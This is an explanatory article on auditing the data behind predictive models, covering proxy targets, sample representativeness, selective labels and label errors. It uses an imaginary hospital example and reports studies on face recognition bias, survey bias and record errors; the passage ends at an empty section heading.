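# Auditing training data and prediction targets in machine learning

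## How a model gets from past records to a decision

Auditing training data and prediction targets means checking what a predictive model learned from, rather than how well it learned. These models estimate things about people, such as whether a patient will fall seriously ill, a defendant will come back to court, or a job applicant will do well. A computer derives a model's rules from records of past cases, and those records are its only standard of what is true. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that most American hospitals now use such models, and that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk assessment tool before trial.

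A model can go wrong before anyone fits it. The past cases may not resemble the people to whom a hospital or court will apply the model, the records may contain entry errors, or the recorded outcome may differ from what the decision-maker wants to know. The usual tests of a model can miss all three faults, so auditors have to check for them separately.

### From patients to a list of names

Take a hospital that looks after 10,000 adults with long-term illnesses. It has enough nurses to offer 1,500 of them extra care, meaning regular calls, home visits and help with medicines, and its managers want those places to go to the patients who will need them most over the coming year. (This hospital is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

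The 10,000 adults are the target population, the people on whom the hospital will use the system. Data for the coming year doesn't exist yet, so the hospital's analysts select 5,000 patients from past records whose histories cover at least two years. They set aside 1,000 of these at random for testing and use the other 4,000 as the training sample. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the assumptions behind such systems, describes the sample as one "that we hope resembles the population", but nothing in the fitting procedure checks whether it does.

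For each patient, the analysts extract features and a label. The features are age, diagnoses, prescriptions and number of visits, all taken from the first year. The label comes from the second year and is the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict. The managers want to know who needed care, but no column in the files records that. Institutions collect most of their data to run their own affairs, as Liu and colleagues point out, and in health care much of it exists to support insurance billing. So the analysts choose as their target variable whether the patient had an emergency admission to the hospital in the second year, which the files do record. This is a proxy target because it takes the place of the intended outcome, which is need.

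Fitting the model means searching for the combination of features that best predicts the label across the 4,000 cases. The model may be a simple weighted sum or a large neural network, and the faults auditors look for arise with either. The fitted model turns a new patient's features into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance of an emergency admission.

The hospital turns scores into decisions by ranking its 10,000 patients and offering the places to the top 1,500, so everyone above a certain threshold score gets an offer. Here, capacity sets the threshold. In other cases, people choose it by weighing false positives against false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for ovarian tumors, where experts often recommend advanced surgery once the estimated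 probability of cancer reaches 10%. Doctors who adopt that threshold accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor.

The sickest patients are not always the ones whom extra care helps most, so even a perfect forecast of need would not fully determine who should get it. Liu and colleagues describe an American program that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted a long spell on benefits. The predicted length of the spell had little relation to how much the services helped. An audit of the training data cannot resolve this problem, which concerns the effect of the decision.

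### Notation and the four audit questions

Five symbols make the weak points of the chain easier to locate.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X | features | age, diagnoses, prescriptions, visits |
| Y | intended outcome | need for care in the coming year |
| Y' | recorded label | emergency admission on file |
| G | group | for example sex, race, or rural against urban |
| S | whether a case entered the data (1 if so, 0 if not) | whether the patient is among the 5,000 |

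The managers want to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that a patient in the target population with features X will need care. The model estimates P(Y' = 1 | X, S = 1), the chance of a recorded admission among patients in the data with those features. An auditor asks four questions about the difference between these probabilities.

1. Does the sample match the population? Patients who move house often may lack two years of records. They are among the 10,000 and missing from the 5,000.
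2. Are the records right? If an ambulance took a patient to a different hospital, the files show no admission. This is label error: the label misrecords the very thing it is meant to record. Features can be wrong in the same way.
3. Whose outcomes did anyone record at all? Suppose the hospital had followed up only those patients whom a doctor once referred to its clinic. The rest would have features and no label, and the analysts would have to drop them. Labels that exist only where an earlier decision let the case through are selective labels.
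4. Is Y' a fair stand-in for Y? A patient may be gravely ill at home and never go in. The entry "no admission" is then perfectly correct, and it still misleads about need. A systematic difference of this sort between the label and the intended outcome is label bias.

The patient who moved and the patient whom no doctor referred both have S = 0. Analysts may be able to find the first patient's records, but nobody ever observed the second patient's outcome. Auditors also need to ask each question separately for each group G, because a fault that is small on average can be large for a minority.

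Researchers use different terms for these faults. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on proxy labels, lists selective labels and selection bias as problems separate from label quality, and uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for several faults in proxy labels. Liu and colleagues write of a "proxy-construct mismatch". A construct is a quantity, such as need or academic success, that people cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements.

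### Proxy targets and proxy features

The word "proxy" has a second use. A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that the law restricts using in decisions. Postcodes are the standard example. Where people of different races live in different neighborhoods, postcodes give a model a good deal of information about race, even if the analysts deleted the race column.

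*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examined predictive systems under American employment law. It treated the choice of target and the make-up of the training examples as separate sources of discrimination, with proxy features as a further one. The *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarized the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, with the example of Evolv, a company whose software predicted which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because of residential segregation, that distance could also track race, and the company dropped it.

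Evolv's prediction was accurate. Barocas and Selbst class such models as "too good" because the harm comes from a real correlation. How strong the correlation must be before a feature counts as a proxy is disputed. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, gives zip code, income and prior arrest as commonly cited examples and finds the definition far from obvious.

Replacing a proxy target is a separate repair from removing a proxy input. If the hospital removes postcodes from X, its model still predicts admissions, although the managers asked about need. Finding a better label would address that problem but leave the postcodes in X. The same kind of event can be both an input and a proxy target, as when a courtroom tool uses earlier arrests to predict a new arrest, which stands in for a new offense. Health-care cost has also served as a proxy target for need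 in systems that choose patients for extra care.

### What the usual test scores measure

The analysts test their model on the 1,000 patients they set aside and compare its choices with the labels. At a threshold that picks 15 patients in every 100, they get these counts.

| | Admission on file (Y' = 1) | No admission on file (Y' = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for extra care | 60 | 90 | 150 |
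| Not chosen | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of admitted patients whom the model left out, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without an admission whom it picked, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all choices that agree with the label, is 87%, which is lower than the 90% that a rule choosing nobody would get.

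A model is calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. Of the 150 chosen patients, 60 (40%) were admitted, so their scores should average about 0.40. If they averaged 0.80, the model would be overstating the risk twofold, even if it ranked every patient in the right order.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well the scores rank patients. It is the chance that a random admitted patient has a higher score than a random patient who was not admitted, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the model gave just two scores, a high one to the chosen patients and a low one to the rest, the table would be enough to calculate the AUC. The admitted patient would have the higher score in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of such pairs. The two patients would tie in another 42%, and ties count half, so the AUC would be 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75.

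A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The ovarian tumor model in Van Calster and colleagues' example had an AUC of 0.91. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery, however high her risk. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a good AUC and good calibration don't show that a model is ready to guide decisions, since neither accounts for how much each kind of error harms the patient.

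### When the test data share the flaws of the training data

All of these figures compare the model with Y'. Nobody has yet compared it with Y.

Suppose a team of nurses visits all 1,000 test patients at the end of the second year. They find that the 100 admitted patients did need care, and so did 50 others who never came in because they live far out in the country and had no one to drive them. The model chose 5 of those 50 and left out 45. The analysts had counted the 45 among the 810 apparently correct refusals, and the 5 as false positives, although the model was right to choose them. The model therefore missed 85 of the 150 patients who needed care, or 57%, compared with the 40% measured in the test. When the outcome is need instead of admission, the AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.67.

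The labels can also hide a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose 20 of the 100 admitted patients were rural and 80 were from the town, and the model chose 12 of the rural patients and 48 of the town patients. The false negative rate is 40% in both groups, so an auditor who relied on the labels would report equal treatment. When the nurses' findings are included, the model missed 53 of 70 rural patients in need, or 76%, compared with 40% in town. A larger test set drawn from the same files would only give a more precise estimate of the incorrect 40% rate for rural patients.

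The test can't answer the other three audit questions either, for the same reason. The analysts split one set of files at random into training and test halves, so patients missing from the files are missing from both halves, as are patients without a recorded outcome, and a clerk's habitual mistake appears in both.

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) measured this effect by experiment. They started from student records in which men and women passed at nearly the same rate, treated those records as sound, and then damaged copies. In some copies they lowered the male students' results before applying the pass mark, which produces label bias. In others they deleted students, for instance by removing weaker male students more often than stronger ones. They trained models on the damaged copies and tested each model on both damaged and original data.

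When Legast and colleagues lowered students' results, the damaged test data gave the wrong accuracy and the wrong gap in error rates between men and women. Measures that use only predictions, such as the difference between the rates at which a model passed men and women, were the same on the damaged and original data. When they deleted students instead, all five measures they tried were wrong, though the largest errors were smaller than with lowered results (label bias). Deleting weaker men made the models look fairer than they were. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which many researchers take for granted, disappeared when the team tested on the original data. Because the team chose the damage, the experiment shows that flawed test data can mislead and in which direction, but not how often this happens with systems in use.

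*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) examines labels whose relation to the intended outcome differs between groups. It finds that fitting a model more closely to such a label within each group, for example by training a separate model for each, can introduce unfairness with respect to the intended outcome. At the hospital, a model fitted closely to rural patients' admissions would give them lower scores than equally sick patients in town, because rural patients are seldom admitted.

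External validation means testing a model on people from another place, period or setting where doctors might use it, whereas internal validation uses the population that supplied the training data. Liu and colleagues report that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in external tests while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. External validation can reveal that a sample did not match the population, but it is much less likely to reveal that the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the intended one. If the imaginary hospital sent its model to a second hospital that also records only admissions, that hospital's data would also omit the sick patients who stayed at home.

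## Whether the training sample matches the people the system is used on

People who build a model often call its training sample "representative", but the word has several meanings, and a sample can satisfy one while failing another. It can mean that the sample contains every group in the same proportion as the population, that it includes at least some cases of every relevant kind, or that it has enough cases from each group for the model to work reliably on that group.

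Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 10,000 adults are on dialysis, and that 30% of dialysis patients have an emergency admission in a given year. A sample of 4,000 patients with the same makeup as the hospital's population would include 40 people on dialysis, 12 of them with an admission, which is too few to learn much from. A sample with a single dialysis patient would be useless for predicting admissions on dialysis, even though it would meet a loose standard of coverage. The analysts could add the records of 360 dialysis patients from neighboring hospitals to the sample of 4,000. The model would then have 120 admissions of dialysis patients to learn from, but dialysis patients would make up 9% of the sample instead of 1%. The admission rate in that sample would be nearly 12%, while the true rate among all the hospital's patients is 10%.

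Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the ambiguity to the beginnings of survey sampling. In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer, a Norwegian statistician, proposed that governments could study part of a population instead of counting everyone. He wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the nation. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can be a miniature in every respect, because nobody can check every variable, and all the combinations of variables would have to match too. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman avoided this problem by applying the word "representative" to the method of selection instead of the sample. If statisticians know each person's chance of selection, they can correct for unequal chances and calculate how far off an estimate is likely to be. Most training data don't come from such a method. The hospital's files,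 for example, cover only patients who came in and stayed long enough to leave two years of records.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, used census survey data to predict the incomes of Californians, first with a training set of 156,532 people and then with samples a fifth that size. One sample, a miniature, matched the full data's proportions by age, sex and race. Another, a coverage sample, deliberately favored people with unusual features. The miniature did almost as well as the full data, with a mean squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912, while the coverage sample's error was about 5% higher, at 0.8321. But the coverage sample led to more equal treatment of White and Native American people. A measure of how much errors depended on group, given people's actual incomes, was 0.0010 for the coverage sample and 0.0017 for the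 miniature. Native Americans were 0.9% of the data, so the miniature contained only about 280 of them.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also read 140 papers from 2021 that introduced new datasets. The creators described their data in terms of coverage in 93 of them and as a miniature in 25 (some did both). In 12, the creators called the data representative without giving a reason.

### Why a large sample may be worth little

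A very large sample can give a worse answer than a small one if the people in it differ from the people outside it. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the resulting error in an average.

As before, S is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and Y is the outcome. Meng assumes that the recorded values are correct. Let f be the share of the population in the data, which is also the average of S. The average outcome among recorded people equals the population average of S × Y divided by f, since multiplying by S removes everyone who is missing. The error is the difference between this and the true average:

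error = (average of S × Y − f × average of Y) / f

The part in brackets is the covariance of S and Y. A covariance is the correlation of two variables multiplied by both their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this and dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any dataset, however people got into it.

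Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election and estimated, from a large election survey, a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, stated their preference with a correlation of that size, and the vote were evenly split (σ = 0.5), the error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, or 2.5 points when n is roughly 400, so the estimate from 2.3 million answers would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400 people.

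A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of −0.005, such as when 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer and 1.05% of everyone else does. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be less than a tenth of a point, so a researcher who relied on it would be almost certain of a wrong result. Meng summarizes the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". If the population were ten times larger with the same 1% response rate, there would be 23 million answers and the error would still be 2.5 points.

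An analyst cannot calculate ρ from the sample, because S is 1 for everyone in it. Meng could estimate it only after the election, when the true result was known. Vaccination records allow a similar check. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of vaccine uptake in India with the figures from CoWIN, the country's vaccination platform. The survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than the one with 2,700. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a critical response to work of this kind, objects that the correlation captures only sampling bias and leaves out other survey errors, so it is not enough to judge whether a dataset suits a given purpose. This objection is fair, and the limit it describes already follows from Meng's assumption that the records are correct.

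The formula concerns averages, and Meng left individual predictions to separate work. A model's error rate is an average, however, so the formula applies to it. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong for 13% of the 5,000 patients in the files and 19% of the 5,000 who are missing from them. The error rate across all 10,000 is 16%, but a test on the files would give about 13%.

The effect on the model's predictions depends on how the sample is skewed. If the files underrepresent people over 80, but those included resemble those left out, the model can still learn the right risk for that age, provided there are enough of them. In the notation above, P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) then equals P(Y = 1 | X). If the files contain only the over-80s who were fit enough to travel to the clinic, the model learns too low a risk for that age, and more records of the same kind won't correct it.

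### Comparing the sample with the population

An audit starts with a written definition of the target population, including place and period. An auditor can check a definition like "adults with a long-term illness registered with this hospital in the coming year", whereas "patients" is too vague. The auditor then needs a reference source that describes that population, such as a census, a patient register or an insurer's membership list. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

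Which gaps matter depends on the definition. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a review of clinical models trained on American patients, in which 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states supplied no patients. That may not be a problem for a Boston hospital that wants a tool for its own wards, but it is for a company that sells the tool nationally.

Next, the auditor compares one attribute at a time. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to run such checks on its own data. One measure, the standardized mean difference, is the difference between the sample's average and the population's, divided by the standard deviation. The paper treats a value below 0.1 as negligible. If 20% of the hospital's patients are rural but only 14% of the sample is, the value is 0.16, which needs attention. Another measure,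 the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. It can detect differences that don't show up in the average, such as a sample with too many middle-aged people and too few of both the young and the old.

The 0.1 rule works badly for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population and 0.3% of the sample, the standardized difference is about 0.09, so the sample passes even though the group's share is 70% lower than it should be. The auditor should compare the counts for small groups directly.

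A sample can also match the population on each attribute separately but not on their combinations. Suppose half of the patients are rural and half are over 65, in both the population and the sample. The sample could still consist entirely of younger people from towns and older people from the country. Checking combinations quickly splits the data into many small groups, though. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used only three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories in their miniature, which gave 54 cells.

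An auditor who has individual records from the population can test many features together by mixing those records with the training sample and training a classifier to predict which source each record came from. If the classifier does no better than guessing on records it hasn't seen, with an AUC near 0.5, the sources look alike on those features. An AUC of 0.8 means they differ a lot, and the features the classifier relies on most show where. This test has the same weakness with small groups. If the sample lacks a group that makes up 2% of the population but otherwise matches it, even the best possible classifier reaches an AUC of only 0.51. The test also can't detect differences in anything that neither source recorded.

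A sample that matched last year may not match now, so the auditor repeats these comparisons for each year and each site. The mix of patients may shift, for instance when the hospital takes over a nursing home, and a comparison of features will show that. The relation between features and outcome may also shift, as when a new home-care service keeps people out of the hospital who would once have needed a bed. Their ages and diagnoses look the same as before, so the auditor can detect the change only from outcomes, either by training a model on earlier years and testing it on the latest one, or by training on all sites but one and testing on the site left out.

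The auditor measures performance for each group and reports a confidence interval with each figure. If 2% of a test set of 10,000 cases belong to a particular group and 10% of those are positive, the group has only 20 positive cases. If the model detects 16 of them, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The model may be missing as many as two in five of the group's positive cases, or fewer than one in ten. For the other 9,800 cases, with the same positive and detection rates, the interval would be about 77% to 82%.

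To measure the small group's detection rate to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 250 positive cases. Since about 10% of the group are positive cases, that means testing about 2,500 members. The group is 2% of the population, so a test set that mirrors the population would need 125,000 people to include that many. Collecting extra test cases from the small group and reporting its results separately requires far less data.

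Even a large dataset can contain few cases from a smaller group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. Of the 3.4% who were Hispanic, 10.3% died. A test set of a quarter of all the patients would contain about 23 deaths among Hispanic patients.

### Face recognition

Much of the public evidence on how well systems perform for different groups comes from face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and showed that overall accuracy can hide large differences by skin type and gender. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues report in *Representation Matters* (2021) that companies then collected more images of the groups on which their programs did badly, which reduced the errors and often raised overall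 accuracy as well.

British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory reports that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person's photograph was in the database, but that in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups. At a lower setting, which lets weaker matches through, searches produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to figures quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

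A test that measured only how often the right person appeared would have missed this hundredfold difference. The ISO/IEC 19795-10 standard recommends applying one threshold to everyone and reporting, for each group, how often the system matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this standard.

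Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained when a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the one they knew to be biased. The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from Idemia, and a Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that it has settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. This suggests that the difference in accuracy between groups is avoidable, although finding "no significant variation" also depends on how many faces from each group the laboratory tested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate still found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

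Other systems show gaps of different sizes between demographic groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measured how often systems wrongly match photographs of two different people. One system's rate was 2.5 times the median group's for Indian faces and 0.3 times for White faces, and the highest rate was 8.7 times the lowest. Changing the cut-off for duplicate photographs raised that ratio to 15.7, so the exact figure deserves little weight. For seven openly available systems, the ratio was between 2.8 and 3.6 on ordinary photographs. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences persist in the latest results from NIST, the American standards agency.

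All of these tests examined finished systems, so they show that error rates differ but not whether having too few faces from some groups in the training data caused the difference. The threshold, the quality of the photographs and the design of the model could all contribute. To isolate the effect of the training sample, researchers have to change only the sample.

### How many cases each group needs

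In experiments on five datasets, Rolf and colleagues fixed the size of the training set, varied the share that came from each of two groups, and measured performance on both. One dataset contained photographs of skin lesions, which a model had to classify as malignant or benign. The groups were patients aged 55 and over, who were 43% of the population, and younger patients. Overall performance was much the same across a wide range of shares, but it worsened sharply when older patients supplied less than a fifth of the training images. Performance within each age group varied considerably more than overall performance.

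To describe these patterns, Rolf and colleagues used a formula that can be written as

error in group g ≈ a/n_g^p + b/n^q + c

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own cases increase, the second shrinks as cases from any group increase, and c is the error that remains however much data there is. The relative importance of the terms varied between datasets. Images from younger patients made little difference to the error on older patients' lesions, but images from older patients reduced the error on younger patients' lesions. In data on book ratings, online courses and incomes, the total number of cases mattered more.

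The formula also gives a reason to make a small group's share of the training sample larger than its share of the population. Each extra case reduces a group's error by less than the one before, so the thousandth case from a small group is worth more than the hundred-thousandth from a large one. If two groups are equally hard to predict and the first term falls in proportion to 1/n_g, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the training sample. If the term falls in proportion to 1/√n_g, which is close to what Rolf and colleagues found for a set of animal and vehicle pictures, the group should supply 19%. These shares minimize the average error over the whole population, so in this model the majority's interests don't justify leaving the minority at 10%.

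Real groups are seldom equally hard to predict, and the best share is difficult to estimate in advance. Rolf and colleagues tried to estimate it for the book ratings from a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre in a new training set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. On average, these shares still did better for the worse-off genre than equal shares or population shares did. Such a pilot can guide data collection, but it gives only a rough estimate of the best share.

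### When more data does not help

The constant c matters because adding more cases doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues divide a model's error into three parts. Variance is the error due to chance in which cases were sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias, in their sense, is the error from using a model too simple to fit the pattern. Noise is the error that remains because people with identical features have different outcomes. If noise is higher in one group, analysts need new features that distinguish the people in that group, because more records with the old features won't remove the resulting difference in error.

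Chen and colleagues applied this to a standard dataset of 32,561 Americans, in which the model predicts who earns over $50,000. It missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000, this gap between men and women fell by 40%, and they estimated that with unlimited data it would settle at about four percentage points. The model also wrongly picked 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women as high earners. They estimated that unlimited data would leave this gap in false positives at about eight points.

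They then looked for the group in which the model's error rates for men and women differed most. Among executives and managers, it missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. One possible reason is that "executive or managerial" covers jobs with very different pay, and the other features explain men's salaries within that category better than women's. If so, a more detailed job category might help more than another 10,000 records.

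One study's intensive-care results show that an auditor can't infer a model's accuracy for a group from the group's size alone. White patients were 71% of the data, but the model had its lowest error for Hispanic patients, one of the smallest groups. Its error rate for Black patients was very different from its rate for Hispanic patients, although the two groups died at nearly the same rate (10.9% and 10.3%). Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. By contrast, when the same study predicted book ratings from reviews, it found that adding reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender might eliminate the gap in error between genders.

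Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting a group for more data collection can burden it with surveillance or bypass its consent.

### Reweighting the sample

Analysts who cannot collect more data often use importance weighting, which counts some cases more than others during training or testing. Each case's weight is its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the sample. If rural patients are 20% of the population and 5% of the sample, each one counts four times, and every other patient counts 0.84 times. If analysts chose the sample with known probabilities, they can calculate the weights exactly. Otherwise they have to estimate them, for example with a classifier that predicts who is in the sample, and the classifier's errors carry over into the weights.

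Weighting cannot replace missing information. If a few people are weighted to represent many, chance differences between those few have a large effect on the result. Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. A common formula, which Darmon and colleagues use, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a training sample of 4,000 and a population that is 20% rural, the formula gives these figures.

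| Rural patients in the sample | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 200 | 4 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 200 | about 98 |
| 0 | undefined | 4,000 |

With four rural patients, the weights can still be calculated, but the 4,000 records have an effective sample size of about 98, and the model has data on rural illness from only four people. With no rural patients, their weight would be 20% divided by zero. Software that goes ahead with the remaining patients gives them all the same weight, so the effective sample size returns to 4,000 even though the result describes only the town. An auditor therefore has to check for absent groups before looking at the weights.

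Weighting also assumes that the recorded members of a group resemble the unrecorded members with the same features. If the only rural patients in the files are those who own cars, counting each of them four times adds no information about rural patients without cars. The same assumption often fails for selective labels, discussed below.

In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting had little effect on the course and income data and made predictions worse for the book ratings. On the two image datasets, they also tried a method that minimizes the error of the worst-off group, which reduced errors within groups more than weighting did. Both methods helped most when one group had very few training cases, but neither did as well as starting with a better mix of cases.

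When weighting can't correct the difference between the sample and the population, Darmon and colleagues recommend collecting labels from the missing part of the population, testing how much the conclusions depend on assumptions about that part, or applying the results to a narrower population. To take the last option, the hospital would use the model only for patients in town and leave the choice of rural patients to doctors until the files contain enough of them.

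## Errors in records and labels

A training sample can match the target population closely and still contain wrong values. Some are in the features, as when a clerk types a patient's birth year as 1985 instead of 1958. Others are in the labels, where they are harder to notice because the test data usually contain them too. Labels that are correct but poor proxies for the intended outcome are a separate problem, discussed below.

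### How wrong values enter the data

The simplest cause of errors is a mistake in data entry. Police forces in California share CalGang, a database of suspected gang members. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) reports that a computer search found 42 people whose recorded age at entry was under one year. The police had listed 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". The Sonoma County sheriff's office recorded that a man had admitted gang membership on arrival at the jail, although its own file showed that he had denied it.

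Records can also end up attached to the wrong person. American credit bureaus receive data from about 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and public offices, and have to work out which entries belong to the same person. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains that Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so the bureaus accept a mismatched number if the other details match well enough. Companies that sell criminal background checks have a similar problem. The University of Maryland's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out* reports that more than half of the people in one study had at least one charge on their report that wasn't theirs, and about 90% had a real charge missing.

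Other entries were correct when recorded but are now out of date. Several American states have checked their voter rolls against SAVE, a federal system that looks up citizenship. SAVE starts with Social Security records, which may still list naturalized citizens as noncitizens because many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that SAVE had flagged naturalized citizens as possible noncitizens for this reason. In St. Louis County, Missouri, a revised list cut the number of flagged voters from 691 to 133.

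People paid to label images or texts work quickly, and the categories may overlap. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, has separate categories for missiles and projectiles. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimated that 645 of its missile pictures had the label "projectile", which is not clearly wrong because a missile is a kind of projectile.

### The misclassification formula

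Let p be the true rate of an outcome, m the share of true cases missing from the records, and f the share of all other cases wrongly recorded as positive. Then

recorded rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that 10% of the imaginary hospital's patients have an emergency admission somewhere in a given year. The hospital's files miss 20% of these patients because some ambulances take patients to other hospitals. Clerks also miscode some planned stays, so 5% of the other patients are recorded as emergencies. The recorded rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%. Of the recorded emergencies, 0.045/0.125 = 36% are false, even though the clerks were right about 95% of the patients who had no emergency.

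Suppose these figures hold for patients in town, but rural patients live nearer to another hospital and the files miss half of their admissions.

| Per 1,000 patients | Town | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| True emergency admissions | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, on file | 80 | 50 |
| Wrongly on file | 45 | 45 |
| Recorded rate | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Share of recorded admissions that are false | 36% | 47% |

Town patients appear to have about a third more emergencies than rural patients, and the whole difference comes from the files.

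False positives matter most when the outcome is rare. In at least seven states with about 35 million registered voters, SAVE flagged roughly 4,200 people as noncitizens. If it wrongly flagged one citizen in 10,000, it would produce about 3,500 false flags. The Washington Times (2026) reports that staff who checked SAVE cases by hand were right 98% of the time in 2025, and that at this volume the remaining errors affect thousands of citizens.

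### What a model learns from wrong labels

The effect of errors on a model depends on whether they are random, differ by class or differ by group. A model with plenty of data learns the recorded rate for each kind of patient, so a patient whose true chance of an admission is p gets a score of f + (1 − m − f) × p.

With purely random error, every label has the same chance of being wrong, say 10%, so m and f are equal. Scores move toward 50%: a true risk of 5% becomes 14%, and one of 95% becomes 86%. The order of the patients stays the same, and a 50% threshold still selects the same patients as it would with correct labels. These results hold for a flexible model trained on a lot of data. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that for simple linear models, even mild random error can lead to results close to guessing.

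When error differs by class, m and f are unequal, as they are for the hospital's town patients, whose scores equal 0.05 + 0.75 × p. The scores still rank these patients by true risk, so a hospital that picks its top 1,500 patients is little affected. But a doctor who acts on any score above 10% will treat patients whose true risk is as low as about 6.7%.

Label error that differs by group also changes the order of patients' scores. If the features reveal who lives in the country, a rural patient with true risk p scores 0.05 + 0.45 × p. At a true risk of 40%, a patient in town scores 35% and a rural patient 23%. The rural patient would need a true risk of 67% to score 35%. A fairness test based on the same labels may not reveal this. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a small example in which training on noisy labels makes a classifier look fair when it isn't.

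Wrong labels also distort measured performance. Suppose a model ranks urban and rural patients equally well, with a true AUC of 0.85 in each group. If the label errors within each class are unrelated to the features, its AUC measured against the recorded labels would be about 0.72 for urban patients and 0.66 for rural patients. An auditor might conclude that the model works worse for rural patients, when the gap comes from their less accurate test labels. Measured performance can also be too high, if the model has learned to repeat a mistake that the test labels share.

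### Checking records against their sources

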